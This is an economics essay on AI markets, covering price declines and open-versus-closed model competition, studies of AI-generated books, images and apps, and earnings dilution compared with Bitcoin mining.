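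The lag is longer on some tests. *How far behind are open models?* found, across 17 benchmarks, that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on those whose questions are secret. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the secret tests are probably a better guide to how models perform on new work. The lag is also longer in cybersecurity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put open models at the lower end of that range.

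Researcher Nathan Lambert judged in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that this model had cut the lag behind the leading models to three to five months, from six to nine. Raschka adds that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. That would make their technical lead longer, but customers pay only for models they can use.

### A thousandfold fall in price

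*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens to prices as rivals catch up. Its main source is OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models. OpenRouter handled more than 100 trillion tokens in 2025. The paper uses OpenRouter's prices starting in July 2023 and its daily token counts starting in January 2025, along with records from Microsoft's Azure cloud of how much each firm used each model up to June 2025. To compare quality, it uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that combines eight benchmarks.

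OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and young technology firms, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent use. The data leave out people who use ChatGPT directly. Three of the four economists also worked for Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to models.

Researchers found that the lowest price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years, halving roughly every ten weeks. The price of matching later models, such as OpenAI's o1, fell at least as fast. A cheap model that matches GPT-4's test scores may still be worse at some real jobs, but that could explain only part of a fall this large.

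The makers of closed models seldom cut the price of a model already on sale. Weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weeks and open-weight models in 10.5%. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So the price of a given ability falls mainly because somebody releases a cheaper model with that ability and companies compete to host it. The number of companies running models for OpenRouter's customers rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. Each of the 14 most widely hosted open-weight models had at least ten sellers, while most closed models had one.

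Open-weight models cost 87% less than closed models with the same test score, after allowing for differences such as how much text a model can take in at once. The version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published in the Journal of Economic Perspectives in 2026 uses only the OpenRouter data. It also reports the thousandfold fall and puts the open-weight discount at about 90%.

### Why the average price stayed flat

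Meanwhile, the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid in 2025 stayed near $1 per million input tokens and moved between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens without a clear trend.

Suppose a company pays $1 per million tokens for a model that sorts its customers' emails. A year later, another model does this equally well for 10 cents, and a better one that can also draft replies costs $1. If the company switches to the better model, it still pays $1 per million tokens, although the price of what it used to buy has fallen by 90%. If it sent half its tokens to each model, its average price would drop to 55 cents. A flat average price therefore suggests that most customers switched to better models as prices fell.

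The test scores of the models in use support this. On the index, which scored GPT-4 at 0.24, the model behind the median token scored 0.30 in January 2025 and 0.44 in December. The top models scored above 0.7 in December, but nine-tenths of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes the journal article's comparison with personal computers and smartphones, whose prices fell modestly while their abilities grew enormously.

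The real average price may have fallen somewhat, because OpenRouter's older data don't include the discounts that providers give when a customer sends the same text repeatedly. Still, the figures help reconcile the two views. Users get far more for each dollar, and a provider can go on charging about the same per token as long as it keeps improving its models, but if it stops, the price it can charge falls sharply.

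### The market share of cheap models

Open-weight models did not take most of the market in 2025, despite a discount of about 90%. The introduction to the 2025 study puts their share of tokens consistently below 30%, but the study's chart shows it rising from about 25% in January to 45% in August. It fell to 25% by December, after Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a fast and cheap closed model for programming.

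Open-weight models' share of spending must have been far smaller than their share of tokens. If an open-weight token costs a tenth as much as a closed one, a quarter of the tokens accounts for about 3% of spending, and 45% accounts for less than 8%.

Demirer and colleagues suggest two reasons why more customers did not switch to open-weight models. The benchmarks may miss ways closed models are better, or customers may distrust open-weight models because of their brands, privacy concerns or a lack of support. If customers pay the premium for better work, a rival has to match that work to eliminate the premium, but if they pay it out of habit or distrust, it could disappear as managers get used to the alternatives.

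By July 2026, companies may have been moving to cheaper open-weight models. The chief executive of Kong, a software company, told Axios that use of these models had surged over the previous quarter because the leading closed models were "too expensive". Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said that cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less. One investor expected open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' requests.

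Even that might leave the closed providers with most of the money. If the remaining 5% of requests cost 50 times as much each, they would account for 72% of spending, and at 20 times as much, about half. The closed providers' revenue would depend on having enough work that only the best models can do. Interconnects argues that they keep finding such work, because the best closed models make more valuable tasks possible while open models make the older ones cheap.

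Providers probably can't rely on lower prices alone to raise revenue. Demirer and colleagues compared companies offering the same open-weight model on the same day and found that when a company charged 1% less, its customers used about 1.1% more tokens. A host that halved its price would therefore sell 2.16 times as many tokens but earn only 8% more revenue.

The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small fall in revenue. It also includes customers who moved from one host to another, and OpenRouter's software automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts. If every provider cut its price at once, none could win customers from the others, and total revenue would probably fall in the short run. The long-run effect may differ, because firms take time to find new uses for AI. OpenRouter's token sales grew rapidly in 2025 as prices for a given ability fell.

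### New models and old customers

The leading model on OpenRouter usually held first place for only a few months. The ten most used models in December 2025 processed about 60% of the tokens, and none had existed in February. Among companies, Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, Google's passed 40% by midyear, and xAI took customers from both after August.

Much of the turnover, however, was between models from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's models hardly changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap and fast model released the same month, drew little visible use away from any other model and seems to have attracted new work. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other events in the same weeks could have affected the figures.

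Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used model in two coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, in April 2025, even though Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less for input ($1.25 per million tokens against $3) and scored higher on a coding benchmark (72.9% against 60.4%). Programmers may have noticed qualities that the benchmark missed, preferred the brand, or found that their tools worked better with Claude. Any of these reasons would let a provider keep charging a premium after a rival's model had scored higher on benchmarks.

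Fradkin also looked at two chat and role-play apps, SillyTavern and Shapes Inc, and found that people using each of the four apps sent requests to several models. This doesn't necessarily mean that users switch easily, because they may each prefer a different model. The Azure records, which track individual firms, fit that explanation. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to half in mid-2025, but most of these firms still sent more than 90% of their tokens to one model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that they were mostly experimenting. Azure sold few widely used models except OpenAI's at the time, so its customers had fewer choices than OpenRouter's.

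Before Anthropic sold its shares, PitchBook similarly told investors that it estimated the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to twelve months. It expected switching costs to last longer, because companies had built Claude Code into the systems they use to test and release software.

### How to charge for a lead

While a provider is ahead, its earnings also depend on how it sets prices. *The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) works out the best pricing for a provider with no competitors. Each customer has many tasks and knows how much a good answer to each one is worth, but the provider does not.

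Suppose there are two equally common kinds of customer, and a good answer is worth $10 to one and $8 to the other. If the provider sells the $8 customers all the tokens they want at the highest price they will accept, the $10 customers will buy that package too and pay less than they would have. So the provider makes the cheaper package smaller, including only the tokens that would suit a customer who values a good answer at 8 − (10 − 8), or $6. If the second kind of customer valued a good answer at $5 instead of $8, the same formula would give zero, and the provider would sell them nothing. If the $10 customers were rarer, the provider would lose less when they bought the cheaper package, and would make it larger.

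The provider can earn even more if its customers need AI for different things. A translator may not want a package designed for a programmer, and vice versa. In some cases the provider can then charge each of them the full value of their package, but only if the contract specifies which tasks the tokens are for.

The provider can offer several plans, each with a fixed fee and a price per token, with higher markups for heavier users, similar to the tiers that OpenAI sells. On OpenRouter, providers also sort customers by selling models of different quality. In late 2025, people who used AI to make websites rank higher in search results paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, while those doing legal work paid $0.16.

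Bergemann and colleagues leave out competition. This matters most for the least quality-sensitive customers, because they can use an open-weight model at a tenth of the price instead of buying from the seller's menu.

### The price cuts of 2026

By autumn 2026 the price gap between the best open-weight and closed models was much smaller than 90%. Willison, a programmer who tests new models on his blog, reported that Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice as much. Artificial Analysis gave Kimi a score of 55, behind only Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of three leading closed models at 53. Mozilla found in September that the best open model was three points behind the best closed model and cost 60% as much.

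Closed providers had lowered their prices somewhat. Anthropic was charging $20 per million output tokens for Opus 5.5, a fifth less than the $25 it charged for Opus 4.6 earlier in the year. Moonshot could also charge more because its model was closer to the best. Willison was writing before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, so other companies could not yet host the model and undercut Moonshot's price. The 90% discount was an average across the 2025 market, and open-weight models such as MiniMax M2.5 were still available at about a twentieth of Claude's price.

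The price cuts and contract discounts together cost Anthropic $600 million in the third quarter of 2026, only about 3% of the revenue it would otherwise have had. This is far from the price war that Narayanan and his co-author expect among sellers of similar models, though the shortage of computing power may have delayed one.

### Does Anthropic's revenue have a half-life of 2.6 months?

A figure from Anthropic's prospectus suggests that a lead disappears far faster. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), published in the newsletter Exponential View, reports that more than 80% of the company's current revenue comes from models at most six months old.

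If Anthropic releases equally successful models at a steady rate and the revenue from each one halves every h months, the share of revenue from models more than six months old is (1/2)^(6/h). If that share is 20%, h is 6/log₂5, or about 2.6 months. Nordhaus assumed that innovators' profits decline by 20% a year, which is a half-life of more than three years.

Anthropic's rapid growth makes its older models seem to be fading faster than they are. Its quarterly revenue rose 3.6-fold between the first and third quarters of 2026. For every $100 it takes in now, it took in about $28 six months earlier, all from models that are now more than six months old. Those models still bring in $20 of the $100, so their revenue has fallen by only 28% in six months.

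| Assumed growth in revenue over six months | Implied half-life of a model's revenue |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6 months |
| 2.2-fold (the third quarter's pace) | 5 months |
| 3.6-fold (first to third quarter) | 13 months |

The result is sensitive to the exact share. If models six months old or newer brought in 85% of revenue instead of 80%, the last row would show about seven months.

Even 13 months does not measure how quickly rivals take the profit. If a customer who spent $100 a month on one Claude model switches to a newer one and spends the same, the older model loses that revenue but Anthropic loses nothing. The OpenRouter data show this kind of switch from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7. Rivals can also reduce Anthropic's profit without taking customers, by forcing it to charge less for its newest model, and the age of the models behind its revenue would not show that either.

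Anthropic may offer a better test, because Mowshowitz thinks its models fell behind in the third quarter of 2026, when users disliked several versions of Opus and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter but grew by 47% in the third, about as fast as OpenAI's. Summer may also have been a slow season, and some customers objected to Anthropic's data retention terms for its Fable model. Existing customers were still spending about nine times as much in September as a year before, so Anthropic probably lost mostly new business because of its weaker models.

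## What happened to earnings in markets for books, images and software

Cheaper models lower the cost of making a book, an image or an app for every seller. This dilutes earnings per work if buyers' spending grows more slowly than the number of works. Economists have measured both spending and the number of works in several markets with large amounts of AI-generated work.

### Ten million e-books

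Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) used Amazon's search page to count about ten million new English-language e-books in 30 categories between 2020 and 2025 for *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*. About 100,000 came out each month until mid-2022, and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. Non-fiction grew fastest. The busiest month of 2025 had nine times as many new travel books as the busiest month of 2022 and five times as many self-help books, but only about three times as many romances.

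To find out how much of this came from AI, the two economists ran the first 1,000 words of about 48,000 books through Pangram Labs' AI detector. It flagged hardly any books from before 2023, but 23% of those from 2023, 34% from 2024 and 53% from 2025.

The study had no sales figures for these books, so it measured readership by the number of reader ratings, adjusted for how long each book had been on sale. AI books got about 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month, though the gap narrowed between 2023 and 2025. Much of the gap arises because writers whose earlier books had few readers were more likely to use AI. Between AI books and other books by the same author, the gap was only 35% to 40% as large.

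Reimers and Waldfogel estimated what readers gained from AI books using a standard model of how people choose between products. They used ratings as a proxy for copies sold and inferred from them how much each book appeals to readers. They then calculated how much worse off readers would be without the AI books, allowing for some to choose another new book instead. By this measure, AI books raised the consumer surplus from new releases by 0.4% in 2023, 3% in 2024 and 7% in 2025. The 2025 figure could be anywhere from 3% to 10%, depending on how readily readers swap one book for another.

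The 7% gain in surplus is small given that 1.6 million AI books came out that year. The model implies that the same number of books as good as the human-written ones would have raised the surplus by about 50%. It also implies that AI books made up 53% of the year's releases but only about 12% of readership. The gain is even smaller as a share of what readers get from all books, old and new.

Reimers and Waldfogel found no sign that AI books had driven out established authors. They collected data on every book released since 2008 in eight small categories, such as women sleuths and US travel, and tracked the output of authors who had started between 2010 and 2022. After adjusting for how long each author had been writing, their output held steady until mid-2023 and rose from 2024.

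That evidence covers books rather than income, so an author who earned half as much per book and published twice as many would appear to be doing well. Some of the established authors also used AI, which appeared in about a tenth of their new books.

### Fourteen thousand novels

Chakrabarty and colleagues had better data on earnings. One of the five largest publishers gave them daily sales and prices for Amazon e-books, and they drew a random sample of 14,419 genre novels, nearly all self-published, released between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full text of every novel through Pangram's AI-text detector. The table shows how many novels fell into each group and what they earned from advance orders and their first 90 days on sale.

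| Share of the text that the detector flagged | Share of novels | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 11.3% |

On average, the AI-heavy novels in the bottom row earned about half as much as novels with no AI text. Their share of copies sold rose from almost none in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026.

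Chakrabarty and colleagues first report that the number of novels selling at least one copy in a quarter rose 19.2-fold between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, while quarterly revenue rose only 8.9-fold. Revenue per selling novel therefore fell by 54%. But the sample contains nothing from before 2023, so it can't show how much of that fall would have happened without AI.

To see why, suppose authors release 100 novels every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $200 in every later one. By the thirteenth quarter there are 1,300 novels, most of them old, and average revenue per novel has fallen 74%, from $1,000 to $262, although nothing has changed for any author. The catalogue has also grown 13-fold, only because the count starts from zero. In the real sample it grew 38-fold, so releases did speed up, but by far less than 38-fold.

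Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing novels released in 2023 and 2025 at the same age, using revenue from advance orders and the first 90 days. Revenue per selling novel fell in six of the eight genres. Among novels with no AI text it fell in seven of the eight, so weak AI books pulling down the average don't fully explain the decline. Reimers and Waldfogel found that weaker authors are more likely to adopt AI, which makes the decline among novels with no AI text more striking, because the departure of weaker authors from that group should raise the average for the rest.

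The exception was the genre covering fantasy, the supernatural and horror, where revenue per novel with no AI text rose by 35%. AI text appeared last and spread least in this genre, which Chakrabarty and colleagues take as evidence against a general slump in demand. I would not rely on one genre, though, since readers may have wanted more fantasy.

The timing of the fall in revenue also doesn't neatly match the spread of AI books. Revenue per novel rose for every group in the table in 2024, when AI books were already spreading, and fell only afterwards.

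Novels with no AI text held about 88% of the top 25 places in the genres and months with the least AI, and about 63% in those with the most. This difference doesn't by itself show that those novels sold less, because adding AI books to a list lowers the other books' share of it even if their sales don't change. The top 25 also ranks only the novels in the sample, not everything on Amazon.

Dilution should be worst in Kindle Unlimited, where authors share a fixed royalty pool, and the data are consistent with this. In genres where more of the novels are in Kindle Unlimited, the lead in sales share of novels with no AI text over AI-heavy ones was about 8.5 percentage points smaller. But this compares only a few genres in each group, and the sales data mix subscribers' reading with ordinary purchases. Chakrabarty and colleagues calculated revenue by multiplying copies by price, whereas Amazon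 pays authors per page that subscribers read. Nobody outside Amazon can yet say how much the pool has been diluted.

### The AI novels that made money

A few AI-heavy novels did very well. The best seller in the sample sold 80,431 copies in its first year and took in $643,000, and each of the top fifteen took in at least $220,000. One author name brought in $1.7 million from eight titles in the year after its first AI-heavy release. These sums are what readers paid, so at Amazon's 70% royalty the best seller's author would receive about $450,000.

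The top earners did not get there by publishing many books. A single novel by one of them sold more than the roughly 50,000 copies that Coral Hart reportedly sold across 200 titles. Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing* describes Bill Johns, who has 445 books on Amazon, all written by ChatGPT. He tries to add ten a week, the most Amazon allows, and some have never sold a copy.

Of the 824 author names that Chakrabarty and colleagues could follow after an AI-heavy novel, fewer than half (385) released another in the following year. Of those, 287 published more per month than before, and the busiest quarter of them produced 60.5% of the books. Output is probably more concentrated than this, because one person may write under several names.

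The top-earning AI-heavy novels were also close to existing books. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for rare phrases of five or more words that appeared in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. These phrases made up 45% of the text in the 50 top-earning AI-heavy novels, 38% in the 50 top-earning novels with no AI text, and 19% in award-winning fiction. Self-published bestsellers of both kinds seem to give readers something familiar, which makes it easy to replace one with another.

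### Why the book studies differ

Reimers and Waldfogel's estimate implies that AI books made up 12% of readership in 2025, and Chakrabarty and colleagues similarly found that they made up 12.1% of copies sold over the whole period. The two teams disagree about human-written books. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the average human-written book drew about as many ratings in 2025 as in 2020, while Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the average novel with no AI text was earning less.

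One reason may be that they studied different books. Reimers and Waldfogel covered all 30 categories and included books from ordinary publishers. A loss for self-published novelists would hardly change an average that also includes cookbooks, medical texts and famous bestsellers.

Ratings are also an imprecise measure of sales. In a separate set of books for which Reimers and Waldfogel had both ratings and sales, the correlation was about 0.4 a month after release and 0.6 after seven months. For a book from late 2025, they had to project six years of ratings from the first few months. A moderate drop in sales could easily go unnoticed, and a price cut would reduce revenue without affecting ratings.

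Both studies rely on the same detector, Pangram, which in tests wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts and missed 0.14% of AI texts. Those rates are low for a single 1,000-word sample, but a novel contains many. If Pangram checks 200 passages per novel and its errors are independent, about 8% of entirely human novels will have at least one false alarm and land in the middle row of the table. Hardly any would reach the 25% threshold for AI-heavy novels by accident, so the middle group is the least reliable of the three. Moving that threshold anywhere between 10% and 50% did not change the main result that AI-heavy novels have a smaller share of revenue than of titles.

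Undetected AI text is a bigger threat to the finding on earnings. If authors learned to disguise AI drafts, more AI novels would pass as human, and their weak sales would lower the measured average for human novels. But it would take many disguised novels to lower that average much. If human novels earn $1,000 on average and AI novels $500, and a tenth of the supposedly human novels are really AI, the average drops by only 5%. For a 20% drop, 40% of the supposedly human novels would have to be AI.

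A check by Reimers and Waldfogel suggests that AI text is unlikely to have escaped detection on that scale. If all the growth in releases since 2022 came from AI, the AI share would have been 27% in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 58% in 2025. The detector put it at 23%, 34% and 53%.

Neither team measured what an author earns in a year. If revenue per novel falls by 20% and a novelist responds by publishing 25% more novels, the novelist's income stays the same but takes more work, or more spending on AI, to earn. Established authors could be publishing more while revenue per book falls, which would look a good deal like rent dissipation.

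### AI images on a stock-image site

Images allow a cleaner test, because one large stock-image site accepted AI images in some of its markets but not others. Publishers, bloggers and other firms pay the site a subscription for a set number of images. Every image has the same price, and the artist gets a third of it. In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI images if artists labelled them, except images of real brands, which it excluded because it feared copyright trouble.

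Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, compared outcomes for more than 1,400 ordinary search terms, such as "tennis ball", with outcomes for 395 brand names. Anything that affected the whole site, such as a cut in advertising budgets, should show up in both groups, so the difference between them estimates the effect of AI. They did not need a detector to identify AI images, because artists who hide their use of AI risk losing their accounts and every image in them.

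The newest estimates come from Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*.

| | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

Sales in this market rose, but by less than the number of images, so the average image sold about 23% less often. Sales rose faster than the number of artists, so the average artist sold about 24% more. The site pays artists a fixed share of a fixed price, so the average artist's pay should have risen too.

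The market grew by 82%, but the gain went to people who used AI, and sales by artists who worked without it fell by 28%. The number of these artists fell by almost the same proportion, so their average sales barely changed. Goldberg and Lam think that weaker artists left, which should have raised the average. Because the average didn't rise, the data suggest that individual artists who stayed were selling less. Some of those counted as leaving may also have switched to AI.

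The size of the growth is uncertain. Goldberg and Lam estimated in their 2025 draft that total sales rose 39%, less than half the current figure. In that draft, a sale meant that a newly uploaded image had sold at least once. Buyers like images that nobody else has used, so some of the new sales may have replaced sales of the hundreds of millions of older images on the site.

Some of the displacement came from artists uploading less rather than from lost sales. Artists working without AI uploaded about 14% fewer images in the first six months after the announcement, before many AI images had arrived. They may have been protesting or expecting conditions to get worse.

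The effects varied by subject. Small niche markets had the largest proportional increases in AI images and new artists, and their sales grew most. Pictures of people attracted many AI images, but artists working without AI fared better there than in other subjects. The site requires a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears in a picture, and Goldberg and Lam suggest that this gives photographers of real people an advantage that AI cannot easily match.

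Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found a similar retreat on Pixiv, a large site for anime and manga art. After a well-known image generator launched, illustrators who did not make AI their main tool posted less, and illustrations received less attention from viewers. Comic artists were less affected, because a comic needs a consistent style across pictures.

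### A leaked model and a boom in commissions

An earlier episode turned out better for artists. In October 2022 hackers stole an image model from NovelAI, a company that sold a service for drawing anime characters, and published it. People in China had little access to such tools before the leak, but afterwards anyone with a suitable computer could make anime pictures for almost nothing.

Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, studied 197,068 orders on a leading Chinese site where customers commission pictures from freelance artists. They compared orders for anime characters, which a leaked AI model could draw, with orders for wallpaper, which it could not. They report that the average price fell by 64%, the number of orders rose by 121% and revenue rose by 56%.

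These figures do not fit together as ordinary percentages, because 36% of the old price times 221% of the old orders is only 80% of the old revenue. They do fit if they are differences in logarithms, which regressions of this kind usually produce, because −0.64 and 1.21 add up to 0.57. In that case the price fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75%. The reported change in revenue is an increase on either reading.

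Nearly all the growth came from cheap orders for personal use, while commercial orders hardly changed. Artists who had joined the site before the leak received 97% of the orders after it, so they collected most of the extra money. But the data end in February 2023, less than five months after the leak, which gave newcomers little time to build a reputation. Image models were also poor at following detailed instructions then, so customers still had good reason to hire an artist.

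### More code, more apps, the same number of users

Cheaply produced software must still go through several steps before a customer pays for it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer and agents that work alone.

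| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

AI tends to write more lines of code than necessary, which makes line counts a poor measure, but this cannot explain why the gain keeps shrinking between commits and releases. Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage below with human work, such as reviewing and testing. If output at one stage rises by a factor of A and people do no more work at the next, output there rises by a factor of (0.75A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3). They chose the numbers in this formula to match the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code.

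By this formula, even unlimited free code would raise the number of files by only 59%. Applying the formula four more times, to reach releases, gives a gain of about 9%. The agents increased releases by more than that because they also help with some of the later stages.

Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month to 13,000. New Google Play apps had a long decline to 42,000 a month, then recovered to about 60,000.

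Total use of new apps did not rise with the number released. Over the first three months after release, total ratings for each month's new iPhone apps and total downloads for each month's new Android apps stayed roughly flat. Downloads of new Chrome extensions fell, continuing an earlier decline. If the number of new iPhone apps doubles and total ratings stay the same, the average new app gets half as many ratings.

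The share of iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86% during 2025. The number of apps that found a modest audience may still have grown, because more apps came out. For example, if releases doubled from 40,000 to 80,000, the number with at least ten ratings would rise from 8,400 to 11,200. The figures are therefore not enough to support the conclusion by Demirer and colleagues that the extra apps are not even serving small audiences with unusual tastes.

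The extra apps may be worse than the old ones, or people may not have discovered them yet, and the data cannot show which. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use and apps that people make only for themselves. Ratings and downloads do not measure income either, since a plant-care app with 200 subscribers could earn more than a free one with 20,000 users.

### Why some markets grew

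Cheaper production enlarged the market for anime commissions, such as portraits of favourite characters, because lower prices brought in customers who would not have paid the old price. On a logarithmic interpretation, each 1% fall in price went with about 1.9% more orders. A figure above 1 means that lower prices increase total revenue.

Novels and apps were already cheap before generative AI. A self-published romance costs a few dollars, a Kindle Unlimited subscriber pays nothing extra for one, and many apps are free. People don't read more novels or use more apps mainly because they lack time, and cheaper production does not give them more. So new works mostly take readers and users from other works.

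It also helps artists if customers order what they want. A customer who commissions a portrait describes it to an artist, so the portrait doesn't have to be found among the pictures of a hundred new artists. In a store, every new work competes for the few places shoppers look at.

The stock-image site may fit the same pattern, even though its prices were fixed and its catalogue was already enormous. Its buyers need a picture of one particular thing and may buy nothing if the site does not have it. That would explain why sales grew most in small niche markets, where a new image is more likely to fill a gap. In large markets, the quality of the images that buyers chose improved less, which Goldberg and Lam read as a possible sign of congestion.

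When a market grows, the people already in it may gain or lose. Established artists gained from the boom in commissions, while stock-image artists who worked without AI lost more than a quarter of their sales even though their market was expanding quickly. This is probably because commission customers still went to an artist for their cheap pictures, and most of the artists they chose had been on the site before the leak. On the stock-image site, newcomers' pictures appeared in the same search results and at the same price as established artists' pictures.

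Nobody has measured earnings for the kind of book the tutor writes. Releases of non-fiction guides are among the fastest growing, but Chakrabarty and colleagues covered only fiction, and Reimers and Waldfogel had no revenue figures. Unlike most novels, guides also compete with chatbots, since a reader can ask one the question instead of buying a guide. If readers did that, their total spending on guides would shrink even as the number of guides grew. Goldberg and Lam considered the same risk for images and thought it small, because buyers pay the site partly for clear legal rights to the pictures, a protection that a houseplant guide lacks.

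## Who kept the money in earlier digital gold rushes

It is too early to tell who will hold the profits from AI-generated books, images and apps in ten years, but Bitcoin mining, content farms and the first mobile apps are old enough to show who kept the money in earlier rushes.

### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency that works without a bank. Computers compete to add each new batch of payments, called a block, to a public record. To win, a computer has to find a number that meets a mathematical condition, which it can only do by guessing. The owners of these computers, known as miners, receive new bitcoins and users' fees for each block they win. Every 2,016 blocks, the Bitcoin software adjusts the difficulty so that somebody wins about every ten minutes, however many computers are guessing. Extra machines therefore divide the same reward among more guesses without producing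 more bitcoins, much as in Tullock's contest.

*Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2024) writes the free-entry condition as N × c = p, where p is the reward for a block, N is the number of units of computing power in use, and c is the cost of running one unit for the time it takes to find a block. That cost includes electricity and a normal return on the money spent on the machine.

Bitcoin traded at $58,576 on 30 November 2026, according to CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained*. The winner of a block gets 3.125 new bitcoins, worth about $183,000 at that price. Fees had recently been adding 0.61%, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026), which brings the total reward to about $184,000.

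CoinLab also reports that each petahash per second of computing power, or a million billion guesses a second, earned $25.70 a day, about 18 cents per block. That means about 1.03 million of these units were sharing each block's $184,000 reward. If each unit cost 12 cents per block to run, miners would be spending $124,000 to win $184,000. Newcomers would then add machines until there were about 1.5 million units and the whole reward went to costs. Budish points out that this spending does protect the currency, because an attacker needs more computing power than all the honest miners together.

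The condition describes the long run, but in the short run much depends on the machines. Hobbyists mined on personal computers in 2009, switched to graphics processors in 2010, and from 2013 bought chips that can only mine. The owner of such a chip will keep running it as long as it earns more than its electricity costs, even if it never earns back its purchase price.

In Prat and Walter's (2018) *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining*, miners buy new machines only when the revenue per unit of computing power reaches a ceiling at which a new machine just pays for itself. If the price of bitcoin keeps rising, the new machines push this revenue back under the ceiling. If the price falls, miners stop buying machines but keep running the old ones.

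Prat and Walter fitted only two numbers to the history of the Bitcoin network's computing power, and their model followed that history closely from April 2011 to January 2013 and from October 2014 to March 2017. They left out the months in between, when single-purpose chips were taking over. The model fit less well after sudden jumps in bitcoin's price, when miners had to wait for machines to arrive and revenue briefly rose above the ceiling.

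The ceiling also fell as machines improved. Prat and Walter estimate that in the second period the cost of a unit of computing power more than halved each year. A machine that earned $10 a day when new could therefore earn at most about $4.70 a day after one year and $2.20 after two. If its electricity cost $3 a day, its owner would have had to switch it off within about nineteen months. In the published version of their paper, Prat and Walter (2021) conclude that a significant share of the rewards went into equipment and that miners' own gain was limited.

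### Miners' margins

*Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026) compares two machines made by the Chinese company Bitmain, assuming electricity costs five cents per kilowatt-hour. The table applies the same method to earlier dates, using revenue figures from *Hashprice At All Time Lows* (Harper and Farahani) and Hashrate Index's *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series* (2026). The table leaves out the costs of the machines, repairs and cooling.

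| Date | Daily revenue per unit of computing power | Left after electricity, newer machine | Left after electricity, older machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 November 2025 | $35.06 | $5.09 a day | $0.90 a day |
| March 2026 (average) | $31.27 | $4.07 a day | $0.44 a day |
| 29 November 2026 | $25.93 | $2.63 a day | −$0.20 a day |
| 6 December 2026 | $19.04 | $0.77 a day | −$1.03 a day |

Each of these revenue figures was a record low at the time, so the table shows miners on bad days. Belov expected the next adjustment to cut mining difficulty by 6.59%, which would raise revenue per unit by about 7%, but the older machine would still lose money.

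Listed mining companies had wider margins before the price of bitcoin fell. TheMinerMag's *May June 2025 Report* (2025) puts their median direct cost, excluding overheads and interest, at $52,000 per bitcoin in the last quarter of 2024 and says it was rising. A bitcoin was worth $93,390 at the end of 2024. At the 30 November 2026 price, the same direct cost would leave less than $7,000 per bitcoin.

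*Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (2021) models miners with different costs and finds that their total spending equals the whole reward only if everyone's costs are the same. Otherwise, the miners with the lowest costs keep a profit. On 6 December, the newer machine would have cleared $2.52 a day with electricity at three cents per kilowatt-hour and 77 cents a day at five cents. The extra $1.75 is a rent on cheap electricity, and a power company could ask for part of it.

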